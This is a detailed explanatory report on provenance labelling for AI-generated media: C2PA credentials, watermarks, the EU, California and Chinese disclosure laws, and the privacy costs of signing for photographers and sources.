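Fingerprint matching can produce false matches, either by chance or because someone altered one picture to match another. Nemecek and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a false match to give a picture somebody else's provenance. A small edit may also change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. The method works only if the generator has stored a fingerprint of everything it has made, which is expensive.

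Even rare errors add up on a large platform. Suppose people upload 100 million photographs a day and one in 100,000 falsely matches a generated picture (these figures are invented). Automatic labelling would wrongly mark 1,000 genuine photographs as AI-generated every day. An investigator with one important picture can review a possible match by eye, but a platform can't do that for every upload.

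### What a missing label means

In late 2025, a fake TikTok video with no AI label seemed to feature Donald Trump berating his Cabinet over the release of documents about Jeffrey Epstein. More than 3 million people viewed it within days, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). Viewers who took the missing label to mean the recording was real were mistaken.

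*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". A missing platform label is slightly more informative, but only if platforms label most AI content. Let p be the share of pictures in a feed that AI made, and r the share of those that get a label. If platforms never label a real photograph as AI, then:

Pr(AI | no label) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

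The table below uses an invented feed of 1,000 realistic pictures, 300 of them made by AI. The labelling rates of 0% and 95% are also invented. Rijsbosch and colleagues found the other two rates, 33% for deepfakes already in circulation and 61% for their own uploads.

| AI pictures with a label | AI pictures without one | All pictures without one | Chance that an unlabelled picture is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
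| 0% | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 33% | 201 | 901 | 22% |
| 61% | 117 | 817 | 14% |
| 95% | 15 | 715 | 2% |

The customer looking at the brake pad learns very little from a missing label. If 33% of AI-made pictures are labelled, a missing label lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 30% to 22%.

The calculation also treats all AI pictures alike, although people who want to deceive have more reason to remove the marks. The Washington Post found that services for removing Sora's visible watermark had already appeared online.

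Suppose that 50 of the 300 AI pictures are deceptive and that platforms label only 10% of those but 80% of the other 250. The platforms would label 205 of the 300, or 68%, a higher share than in Rijsbosch and colleagues' upload test. But 45 of the 95 unlabelled AI pictures, or nearly half, would be deceptive, compared with one in six of all the AI pictures.

It would be just as wrong to assume that everything without a record is fake. Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of media without provenance as credentials spread, and they worry about people who film human rights abuses without access to a signing device. In every row of the table, the unlabelled pictures include more real photographs than AI pictures. Even if platforms labelled nothing, someone who dismissed every unlabelled picture in this feed as fake would wrongly dismiss 700 of the 1,000.

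## What do disclosure laws require, and can anyone check compliance?

Instagram probably doesn't breach the EU's main rule on AI content when it discards the signed record on the garage's AI-generated picture of a brake pad. That rule, Article 50 of the AI Act, places duties on companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them, and a platform that only distributes other people's posts is generally neither. From January 2027, California will forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping such records. China has required platforms to look for hidden AI labels since September 2025.

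| Place | Who has the duty | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Suppliers of AI generators launched since 2 August 2026 | Add a machine-readable mark and make the output detectable | 2 August 2026 |
| EU | Suppliers of older generators | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| EU | Professional users of AI | Tell people about deepfakes and some published text | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Makers of public generators | Add a hidden disclosure to images, video and audio, and offer a free checking tool | 2 August 2026, or 30 September 2026 for those with up to a million monthly users |
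| California | Large platforms | Detect provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
| California | Websites offering models for download | Not knowingly offer a generator that adds no disclosure | 1 January 2027 |
| California | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Record the device and time by default in new models | 1 January 2028 |
| China | Generators and platforms | Generators add visible and hidden labels, and platforms check for them | 1 September 2025 |

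### The provider marks and the deployer labels

The AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses such a system professionally. If a garage asks ChatGPT for a picture of a brake pad, OpenAI is the provider and the garage is the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 50* page reproduces the current legal text, which requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI output. The mark can be invisible. Providers' methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, and providers may take costs and the state of the art into account.

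The garage has a separate duty if its picture is a deepfake. Besides faces and voices, the Act's definition covers realistic images of objects, places and events that would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that it is enough that the object could plausibly exist. A generated picture of a brake pad that the garage passes off as the customer's own would therefore probably count. The garage would have to tell the customer that the picture is generated, no later than the first viewing and in a way that requires no special software, so it can't rely on OpenAI's hidden mark.

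The deployer's duty for text is narrower. It applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it lapses if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the legal texts, notes that the review must include fact-checking, not just a spelling check. A newspaper whose editor has properly checked an AI-written article can therefore publish it without telling readers that AI wrote it, although the provider must still watermark the text.

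People who use AI privately are not deployers under the Act. The European Commission treats someone who posts their own deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity as outside the Act, unless they regularly earn money that way. An earlier draft of its guidelines may have gone further. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) reported that individuals who publicly spread deepfakes on matters of public interest might have to disclose them. Without that requirement, the provider's hidden mark is often the only disclosure the Act requires for a political deepfake posted from a private account.

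Deployers have had to comply since 2 August 2026. A late amendment gave providers until 2 December to start marking the output of systems that were already on the market. Nobody has to label content from before August. When Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their upload test on 21 September, the providers of many generators in use were not yet legally required to mark output, so an unmarked file was not necessarily a breach.

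### Which edits count

Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing or of changes that leave the original substantially the same. Orrick lists examples from the Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026. Cropping, removing red eye, reducing noise and correcting grammar are exempt, but adding or removing objects and summarising or translating a text are not.

The receptionist could therefore brighten the mechanic's photograph with an AI tool without triggering the duty. Anthropic would have to mark Claude's translation of the mechanic's Portuguese account, even though every fact in it came from the mechanic. It is less clear whether removing the oil stain on the photograph would trigger the duty, because removing dust spots is exempt, removing objects isn't, and a stain could count as either.

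The guidelines list blurring and conversion to black and white both as exempt standard edits and as alterations too substantial for the other exemption. Orrick notes that the guidelines don't clarify this overlap. A cautious company will probably mark the output in such cases, which will put AI marks on more genuine photographs.

The marking duty does not cover source code, very short strings of characters or messages between machines. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt.

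### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50 doesn't say what kind of mark to use. The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which six independent experts drafted for the Commission and published on 10 June 2026. For images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs, the code requires at least two layers of marking: signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and passages under 200 tokens need no mark.

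The Code doesn't name C2PA, but the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026) says C2PA is the only technology that meets the Code's description of the metadata layer. EU regulators therefore depend in practice on a standard written by an association of companies they regulate. The Code requires signatories to protect their signing keys where possible but doesn't specify which trust list to use, so a generator could apparently comply even if validators reported its signer as unknown.

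The European Commission's guidelines let a provider use a single technique if it meets the Act's four requirements. The Commission maintains on its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page that the Code imposes nothing beyond the Act. This is true in that signing is voluntary, but a company that signs gives up some of the freedom the guidelines allow.

A company that signs the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance anywhere in the EU, although following it is not conclusive proof. Companies that don't sign have to justify their own methods. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that they may have to compare their measures with the Code's and answer more requests for information.

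By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labelling, so 56 had signed both. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral had signed the section on marking. The list did not include Adobe, Amazon, Stability AI, ElevenLabs, Runway or Suno, all of which attach Content Credentials to generated content. Authorities have to assess these companies' methods case by case because they are not on the list, though their absence isn't a breach.

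The labelling section offers an optional EU icon with the letters "AI", either alone or with the word "generated" or "modified". Orrick reports that in user tests in several EU countries, people understood the versions with the extra word significantly better. A video needs the label at the beginning, after interruptions and at regular intervals.

### Who tests the marks?

The companies that add provenance marks do most of the checking themselves. The code by Bontcheva and colleagues requires signatories to test their marks before launch and regularly afterwards. The tests have to cover ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping and screenshots, as well as deliberate attempts to remove or copy a mark. No recognised benchmark exists yet, so each company uses its own, and it can choose whether to bring in independent experts.

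The Code also sets no minimum detection rate, so the figures that OpenAI and Mistral published for their text watermarks can't be judged as passing or failing. National authorities can ask for a company's compliance documents and access to its marking and detection tools, so an authority could run its own test.

Companies must provide a free detection tool, which gives everyone else a better chance to check compliance. The tool must cover every kind of mark the company uses, and it must be open to the public if the public may see the content. Companies can restrict text detectors to verified experts because the results are less reliable for text. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers get free access with no limit on volume.

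This makes a simple audit possible. A researcher could generate 1,000 images and submit them to the company's tool. If the tool recognised all of them, the researcher could be about 95% confident that the true miss rate was below

3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

The researcher could then repeat the test with compressed copies, and with genuine photographs to check for false alarms. This would provide independent evidence of the tool's performance, although it would still depend on the company's detector.

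Users can also download the detector's answer as a signed file containing a timestamp and a hash of the content. Such files would have let The Intercept's reporters prove that Gemini gave each of its conflicting answers, but not which answer was right.

Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to connect their detectors so that editors don't have to ask each company separately. They can route queries to one another, add a public signpost to the content showing which detector to use, build a shared detector, or find an equivalent solution. This should save fact-checkers a lot of time, but with the first two methods, the final answer would still come from the company that added the mark.

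### California's duties for generators, platforms and cameras

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and then delayed the start by seven months, to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 took effect. The link is more than a matter of dates. The experts behind the EU's marking rules credited California's law with "an instrumental role" in their negotiations, in a statement that appears in the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). (The statute gives the date as 2 August.)

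California law requires a generator's maker to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. The maker must also provide a free tool that reports on the disclosure. The law originally covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. California removed that threshold on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect, so the law now covers any generator publicly accessible in the state (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026).

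The same amendment, SB 1000, also renames the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool", according to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly. The new name is more accurate, since the tool looks only for a disclosure. The analysis also lists routine edits that the bill exempts, such as cropping, resizing and changes to brightness.

A 2025 amendment extended the law to platforms and cameras. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) cites as one reason that recordings can be powerful evidence and AI has made fakes drastically cheaper to produce. The amendment's text, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), covers social media, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. From January 2027, they must detect provenance data that follows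 a widely adopted specification and show users whether any exists. They must also name the generator or camera, if known, and let people inspect the details.

Such a platform may not knowingly strip this data or a digital signature, again "to the extent technically feasible". That phrase will probably cause disputes, since a platform could argue that keeping a manifest is pointless once compression has broken its hard binding. TikTok's labelled downloads make it harder to argue that signing a new manifest is impossible. A private watermark such as SynthID may fall outside the rule, because it doesn't obviously follow a widely adopted specification.

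The camera rule applies to models first produced for sale in California from 2028. They must let the user include the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the date and time, and must record this information by default. The California Legislature set no standard for protecting the signing key or checking that the pixels came from the sensor. Nikon's Z6III could probably have met these requirements and still signed the picture of the pug.

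California also tries to regulate models that people download and run themselves. A website that offers them may not knowingly include a generator that fails to add disclosures. This rule will be awkward to apply, because whether a model adds disclosures often depends on whoever runs it. For licensed models, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally gave the provider 96 hours to revoke the licence after discovering that a licensee had disabled the disclosure. SB 1000 has since rewritten the duties for licensees.

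Under the 2025 amendment, California relies on the free checking tool and on later lawsuits, rather than requiring approval of a generator, platform or camera before it goes into use.

### China's platforms as checkers

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content give platforms a role in checking compliance. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued the measures in March 2025. AI services must put a visible or audible label on content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

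A platform must check each posted file for the hidden label. If it finds one, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If only the user has declared the use of AI, it describes the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

These grades give viewers some idea of the evidence behind a label, unlike "Made with AI" on X. They also bring in a second company, so the generator is no longer the only source of evidence. But when the platform finds a hidden label, it is passing on information from the generator, and the measures don't require a digital signature that would show who wrote the label. Forging such a label could therefore be easier than forging a Content Credential.

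Users can ask an AI service for output without the visible label. The service may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling the output, but must then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

### Who may remove a mark?

Article 50 doesn't forbid removing a mark. The Code (Bontcheva et al.) partly fills this gap by requiring its signatories to keep recognisable metadata on files that people feed into their systems, ban deliberate removal in their terms of use or documentation, and refrain from selling or promoting removal tools. For open-source models, a note in the documentation is enough. The Code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata on those platforms.

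A user in the EU who strips the label from a ChatGPT picture may break OpenAI's terms without breaching Article 50. California's rule on stripping labels targets large platforms, not individual users. China's measures go furthest, prohibiting anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or from supplying tools to do so.

California's rule will probably preserve the most records if courts read it strictly, because it applies to large platforms, which are easy to find and where ordinary uploads often lose their credentials. People who remove labels to deceive others are hard to identify, and a ban is unlikely to deter someone already committing fraud. The Code's weakest provision on removal is therefore the one that only encourages platforms to preserve credentials.

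### Objections and replies

Companies had little time to prepare for the EU's rules. The final Code appeared 53 days before Article 50 took effect, and the guidelines only 13 days before. The Commission replies that the Act had always set the date and that late guidance doesn't change it. Providers of existing systems got an extension to December, but deployers and providers of new generators did not.

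The technology isn't ready either. The drafters concede that in most cases no single technique meets the Act's four requirements, and they consider detectors that work without a mark too immature to comply. They therefore combine techniques and introduce the interoperability requirements in stages, and the Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years. This is a reasonable way to start, but it makes a breach harder to prove, because a company whose watermark fails after light editing can reply that no other company's does better. Garina expects legal uncertainty to last until authorities have decided some cases.

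Cost was another concern. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025), published by the technology industry association CCIA, considered Article 50 in light of the EU's efforts to simplify regulation. The Act already lets providers weigh the cost of marking, and the guidelines accept that this cost may be disproportionate to a small benefit. Under the Code, a provider with fewer than a million monthly users can charge people who submit unusually large numbers of files to a detector that is expensive to run.

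IP STARS, a guide to intellectual-property lawyers, questions the value of a mark that nobody sees and asks how often people use a detection tool. The Act addresses this by requiring deployers to add a visible label, but that doesn't help when the person posting the picture is a private user or ignores the law. The Code also encourages providers to offer a visible label as an option. California's platform rule addresses the problem more directly, because viewers will be able to see the information where they see the picture.

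The human-rights organisation WITNESS (2026) objected that the second draft of the Code made the whole chain of provenance optional. It wanted the Code to require companies to record the tools and operations involved, while protecting information about people by default. The final version still only encourages companies to record these details. A generator can therefore comply by stating only that AI made or altered the file, which leaves viewers unable to tell a trivial edit from a serious one.

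Compulsory labels also affect free expression, most obviously in satire, where a label can spoil the joke. The EU still requires artistic, satirical and fictional works to disclose deepfakes, but lets them do so in a way that doesn't hamper the audience's enjoyment. A notice in the end credits alone is not enough. Senator Josh Becker defends the Californian law by saying that it informs people without telling them "what to believe". A release from his office makes the less careful claim that people will often learn who created a piece of content, but a generator's disclosure normally identifies the tool and not its user.

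### Penalties and proof

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office enforces it instead if the same company provides both the AI system and the general-purpose model behind it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or if the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

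California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court treated a missing disclosure as one continuing violation, a full year would cost

$5,000 × 365 = $1,825,000

That sum is serious for a small developer but not for Google. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, but deceived members of the public can't, because the law creates no private right of action (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

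By early December 2026, EU authorities had been able to enforce the marking duty against older generators for only a few days, and California's platform rules had not yet taken effect. Breaches of either will be hard to prove. An AI picture on Instagram may lack a mark because the generator never added one, a user removed it, or a platform discarded it, and the file usually doesn't show which. To prove that a generator broke the rules, an authority will have to create new files with it and check them before anyone else handles them. To prove that a platform did, the authority will have to upload marked files and compare them with what comes out, much as journalists and academics have already done.

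## What does signing cost photographers, their sources and small developers?

A platform that stops discarding credentials will keep the labels on AI-generated pictures, but it will also keep whatever a photographer's software wrote into genuine ones. This is harmless for most people, but it could identify someone who films police violence or leaks a recording.

### The filmmaker's name

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in July 2026, is built on seven fictional scenarios. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes the one about a documentary filmmaker. Her distributors require production software that supports C2PA, and during installation she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches these details to every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in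 an advanced panel she has never opened. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She sends the clip anonymously to a press-freedom organisation abroad, but her name is still attached to the file.

C2PA's core format no longer identifies people, but the Creator Assertions Working Group maintains an extension that can add their identities back. An intermediary collects confirmations of a person's identity and attaches them to the file. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a September 2025 report from the World Privacy Forum, a US non-profit, lists driving licences, professional bodies, social media accounts and digital wallets as possible sources. A photographer who wants credit for a picture will welcome this. The filmmaker in the story was exposed without any malfunction or use of AI, because the software had identification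 switched on by default.

The technology makes this scenario possible, but the scenario is not evidence of how often it happens. Ordinary metadata can also contain a name, but anyone can edit it, so it proves little. A verified name under a valid signature is much harder to deny to an employer or a prosecutor.

### Identification without a name

The World Privacy Forum says C2PA tools can record data such as GPS coordinates, altitude, dates, camera and lens models, and depth maps. A single detail rarely identifies anyone, but a series of pictures with times and places can show where a photographer lives and works.

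A signing key that a camera uses repeatedly makes it easy to assemble the series. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) warns that someone could search the web for every picture signed with the same key and look for clues to the photographer's identity. Suppose a photographer posts 200 pictures anonymously, and each has a 1% chance of giving the photographer away, perhaps through a reflection in a window. If every picture has its own key, an unlucky one exposes only itself. If they share a key, one exposes them all, and the chance of that is

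1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The name of the tool alone can identify a source. In another WITNESS scenario, a human-rights organisation removes its name from footage of a conflict zone. But the footage still carries a signature from the tool the organisation uses for its public archive, and few other people in the region use that tool. A popular phone therefore protects its owner better than a specialist app with a few hundred users, even if the app collects less data.

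Signing can also leave traces on other companies' servers. Getting a trusted timestamp usually requires connecting to a server, which may log the device's internet address and the time. The server receives only a hash, but its operator could match that hash to the file after publication. The Pixel 10 avoids this by producing its own timestamps. Viewers can leave traces too when they check a credential online.

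### One key per picture

The Pixel 10's single-use keys keep outsiders from linking a photographer's pictures to one another. Requesting a certificate doesn't require a user account, and Google says its certificate authorities don't log internet addresses. Lynch and Hanna conclude that not even Google could use the credentials to link a person's pictures.

Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, disagrees about the issuer, noting that it can always recognise a certificate it has issued. C2PA signatures depend on X.509 certificates, the kind that websites use, because C2PA chose established technology so that existing systems could adopt the standard easily. Paquin objects to the records an issuer could keep, and Google's promise covers only the records it does keep. The photographer therefore has to trust that Google follows its policy and that no government forces Google to change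 it.

### One signature for everyone

Outsiders can learn even less from Apple's shared signature, but Apple can still tell which sensor took which photograph. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) examined Apple's privacy notice and found that Apple's servers pass sensor identifiers and some photo metadata to the company. Some of this data, such as photo IDs, may remain in business records after the user turns the feature off. The notice also says Apple can't access the raw photograph.

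Apple's servers have to decrypt the raw pixels to develop the picture. Before a phone sends them, it checks that the server is running approved software. Husain and Nguyen tested whether such a check could rule out a program that secretly keeps information about the photographs. They built two small servers of their own and sent 27 public-domain photographs to each. Both servers passed the same checks and returned identical JPEGs, but one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data from which the researchers could reconstruct a small version of the picture.

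The data was a gradient, the set of adjustments that a neural network would make to its first layer after seeing the picture. In a layer that calculates Wx + b from the pixels x, the gradients for output i are related by

∂L/∂Wᵢ = (∂L/∂bᵢ) · x

where L is the network's error. Dividing the first gradient by the second (as long as it isn't zero) gives back the pixels. The researchers recovered a 64 by 64 pixel copy with a maximum error of 0.00000006 per pixel. That is the size of a thumbnail, but it could still be enough to recognise a scene.

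Husain and Nguyen stress that this isn't evidence that Apple trains models on customers' photographs. They did not test Apple's servers, and they put the dishonest program on the approved list themselves. Apple publishes its server software for inspection, so it would have to hide such behaviour from outside researchers. They are right, though, that the check identifies the program but doesn't establish what the program does with the picture. They recommend an explicit ban on learning from the photographs, limits on storage and outgoing connections, and independent verification.

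### Removing details or proving less

Redaction can remove the location from an earlier manifest, but only if somebody remembers to do it, and an older copy of the file or a manifest stored online may still contain the coordinates. Redaction also leaves the signer's certificate in place, which may be what links the pictures.

Redaction also destroys evidence. A newspaper may need to show that a photograph comes from a particular city without revealing the source's street. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) demonstrates a compromise. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here, the hidden location x and a public landmark p satisfy

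distance(x, p) ≤ r

The newspaper has to choose r carefully, because a radius of 10 kilometres leaves an area of about 314 square kilometres where the photo could have been taken, while 500 metres leaves less than one. The proof also depends on the signed coordinates being correct, so a phone with a faulty GPS receiver would produce a valid proof of the wrong place.

Paquin has built prototypes that use similar mathematics to hide the signer. One uses BBS signatures, which let a photographer reveal only parts of a credential, such as membership of a news agency but not a name. Neither the agency nor the public can link two such disclosures. This would suit an agency that doesn't want to know which member took a picture, in case a government demands the name.

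The other prototype starts with an ordinary C2PA signature and replaces it with a proof of roughly this statement:

*A certificate from a trusted issuer was valid on this date, and its key signed this file.*

A newspaper could receive a signed video from a source and publish an anonymised version that doesn't reveal the certificate. The video's original signature follows the current specification, so cameras and certificate issuers wouldn't have to change. But today's validators can't read the anonymised version or the BBS version.

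### Anonymous signers are hard to revoke

Withdrawing trust from a bad signer requires knowing which pictures that signer produced. If an attacker takes over a Pixel 10 and signs a thousand false pictures, each picture carries a different certificate. Google can revoke all of those certificates only if it has a record connecting them, and it could also use that record to link an honest photographer's pictures.

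| Method | Can outsiders link pictures? | Can the company that certifies them? | Can it revoke one device's pictures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certificate used repeatedly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One certificate per picture (Google) | Not by certificate | If it keeps records | If it keeps records |
| One shared signature (Apple) | Not by signature | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signature | No | No | Not without an extra mechanism |
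| Zero-knowledge proof of a certificate | No | No | Not after anonymisation |

The last row is the hardest case. Suppose someone had anonymised the AI-generated picture of a pug that a Nikon Z6III signed before Nikon revoked the certificate. The proof would still pass, because the certificate was valid on the stated date. The proof could also show that the certificate was not on the revocation list, but only as the list stood on the day. After that, a validator could reject the picture only by also rejecting other anonymised pictures from the same issuer.

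Whether revocability or anonymity should take priority depends on how the photograph is used. An insurer has little reason to accept a photograph whose signature nobody can revoke. A source who risks prison has a stronger claim to anonymity, and a newspaper can make up for the lack of revocation by checking the original before publishing the anonymised version. But the newspaper then holds a file that identifies the source, and a court might order it to hand that file over.

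### What C2PA says about the risks

C2PA acknowledges that its standard could harm people. When version 1.0 appeared, WITNESS (2022) explained that it had co-chaired the taskforce that assessed the possible harms. According to C2PA, the taskforce considered the severity, scale, likelihood and frequency of these harms in an internal process that drew on WITNESS's consultations around the world.

The resulting document, which the World Privacy Forum quotes, says governments could issue signing certificates to all their citizens and then use the certificates to suppress speech or "persecute journalists". It also says a tool could follow the specification and still sell users' information.

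C2PA says people should choose what a tool records about them. Its design guidance calls for clear consent before a tool collects data, and earlier C2PA text allows signers to be pseudonymous or anonymous. But C2PA can't force every developer to follow its guidance, and the choice isn't always free. Goldman (2025), in *Big Tech’s standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line*, reported that TikTok opted its users in automatically, and that people who stay out may find their work marked as less trustworthy. WITNESS's filmmaker had to use the software to get her films distributed.

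The Conformance Program could give C2PA more influence, since toolmakers now need its approval to get a certificate that validators trust by default. Leaving out personal details by default would have protected the filmmaker.

A government could require journalists to register before their work can carry a credential, and WITNESS points out that such a law would need no change to the specification. It would be safer to keep identity out of the legal duty altogether. WITNESS (2026) asked the EU to allow user-related data only where strictly necessary, and to leave control of it with the responsible data controllers and rights-holders. This seems achievable for AI labels, which can show that a model made a picture without identifying who asked for it. *Provenance Without Surveillance* (Chandramouli, Jain and Ravi, 2026), a paper by Meta employees, distinguishes fully synthetic content from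 AI-assisted edits because the privacy risks differ.

### The price of being trusted

The World Privacy Forum warned that trust lists could penalise people who aren't on them. C2PA's design guidance included an example in which a signature from an untrusted party appeared to viewers as "invalid". This could harm an independent journalist, since in the experiment by Feng and colleagues an invalid mark made people doubt even true claims. A researcher who had used C2PA on an election-observation mission told the Forum that warnings about unlisted certificates would confuse people and cause distrust.

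Part of the problem has eased because the signer is now normally the tool, so a freelance journalist with a Pixel 10 gets the same trusted status as a reporter at a large newspaper. The Forum also reported that an unnamed camera maker planned to offer signing only to selected media outlets under a separate licence. The Forum's description of a camera that records depth information fits Sony. Sony has since opened its checking service to individual photographers, though they pay an annual fee for the signing licence.

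Entry has become harder for small developers. To get on C2PA's interim list, they filled in a form with their organisation's name, a description of their software application and details of their certificate. That list is now frozen, as Quinn had announced, so newcomers have to go through the more demanding Conformance Program. In mid-2025 the Forum complained that C2PA had published very little about the criteria. Golaszewski and colleagues have since analysed the programme's rules, so that complaint is partly out of date. But large technology companies still hold seats on the steering committee of the association that decides whom validators trust by default.

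Protecting privacy can make signing more expensive. A hypothetical free camera app with 100,000 users who each take ten pictures a day would need a million certificates a day to copy Google's method, which uses a new certificate for each picture. Google runs its own certificate authority and can absorb the cost, but a volunteer project would have to find an issuer willing to provide them.

A developer can avoid all this with a self-signed certificate, which needs no approval. Paquin suggests publishing it on the signer's own website, so people can confirm that the site's owner signed the picture. This works for an artist with a following, but most validators will report the signer as unknown, and reusing the certificate links all the pictures signed with it.

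Small projects can still get through the official process. The Guardian Project, which develops open-source privacy tools, did so with ProofMode Capture. Phones make this easier because the operating system already provides much of the necessary protection. Lynch and Hanna invite other Android developers to use the same security chips and key attestation as Google's camera app. In September 2025, Android was the only platform on which a phone app could reach Assurance Level 2, the highest grade, so developers who wanted it depended on Google's system.

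Signing is also difficult for open-source software, because anyone may change the code and build a new version, and a dishonest change could make the app sign false pictures. Android's attestation therefore identifies the app and the developer who signed it, so that the certificate authority can refuse an altered copy. If a newsroom adapted an approved app to leave out its reporters' locations, the authority would treat the result as a different app, and the newsroom would need to get it approved separately.

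## Can someone other than the toolmaker attest?

Nearly everything in the record of the mechanic's photograph comes from the companies that made the phone and the editing program. Other parties can add evidence. A separate server can date the file, a broadcaster can sign it, and a mathematical proof can show how it was edited. How much each one adds depends on what it is based on, and outsiders are rarely present when the mechanic takes the picture.

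### A clock that sees only a hash

If the camera app uses a timestamp server run by an unrelated company, the customer can learn the latest date the picture could have been made without trusting the phone or its maker. The unrelated company has no stake in the picture. The customer still has to trust the server and the validator, since Golaszewski and colleagues found that validators may accept a timestamp that somebody has replaced.

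Photographers can also use a public record that no single company controls. In *ZK-IMG* (2022), Kang and colleagues suggest publishing the hash of an edited photograph, with a proof of how it was made, while keeping the photograph secret. When the photographer later releases the picture, anyone can calculate its hash and confirm that the picture existed when the hash was published. This would suit an investigation that has to hold back its evidence.

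An outside server could also supply the earliest date if the camera signed a fresh token from that server together with each picture. The iPhone does this, but with tokens from Apple. In either case, the server can't check what was in front of the camera, so it would have dated the AI-generated pug in the airliner just as it would a news photograph.

### A second signature

For people and organisations that want to sign as themselves, C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* points to the extension from the Creator Assertions Working Group. According to *C2PA & CAWG* (2025), a presentation published by LF Decentralized Trust, C2PA covers "what and how", and the working group covers "who".

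The extension is called the identity assertion. Suppose the mechanic wants to stand behind the photograph by name. Under the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), the process is roughly this:

1. The camera app prepares its assertions, including the hard binding that contains the hash of the picture.
2. It lists the hashes of the assertions that the mechanic wants to endorse.
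3. The mechanic's own key signs that list.
4. The app adds the result to the manifest as one more assertion, then signs the whole claim with the app's key.

If a₁ is the hash of the note "taken in our workshop on Tuesday", a₂ the hash of the location and a₃ the hash of the hard binding, the two signatures could be

- s(mechanic) = Sign(mechanic's key, a₁ and a₃)
- s(app) = Sign(app's key, a₁, a₂, a₃ and the hash of the identity assertion)

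Here the mechanic vouches for the note and the picture but not for the location. The app's maker can't produce the mechanic's signature, so the customer has a second piece of evidence, independent of the first key. If a photographer signs a picture in the same way, a newspaper could add a third signature covering the photographer's to confirm that the photographer works there.

According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, an intermediary that has confirmed a person's identity can also sign on that person's behalf. The customer then has to decide whether to trust the intermediary. Anyone can create an identifier and use it to sign a statement that they are a famous photographer, and the signature will be valid, so the software library described in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* trusts only intermediaries on an explicit list. Somebody has to maintain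 that list, just as C2PA maintains one for toolmakers.

A named signer can lose a job, a court case or a reputation over a false statement, which is a good reason to take the signature seriously. But a signer who didn't make the tool may still have a stake in the result, just as a mechanic who inspects a car may want to sell a repair.

### Publishers that sign

News organisations have gone further with this than individuals. In 2024, the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) launched a list of verified news publishers. IPTC checks the publisher's identity, a certificate authority issues the certificate, and the publisher signs its own content (IPTC, 2024). The list has included the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle, and the French news agency AFP. IPTC says that the certificates do not reflect any judgement of a publisher's editorial position,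 so a place on the list shows who published something but not how careful the publisher was.

France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025, and IPTC calls it the first news provider to routinely sign its daily output. Others are still experimenting. AFP, for example, expects to finish developing a trial system for signing video in the first quarter of 2027, according to 久遠 (2026), in *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ*.

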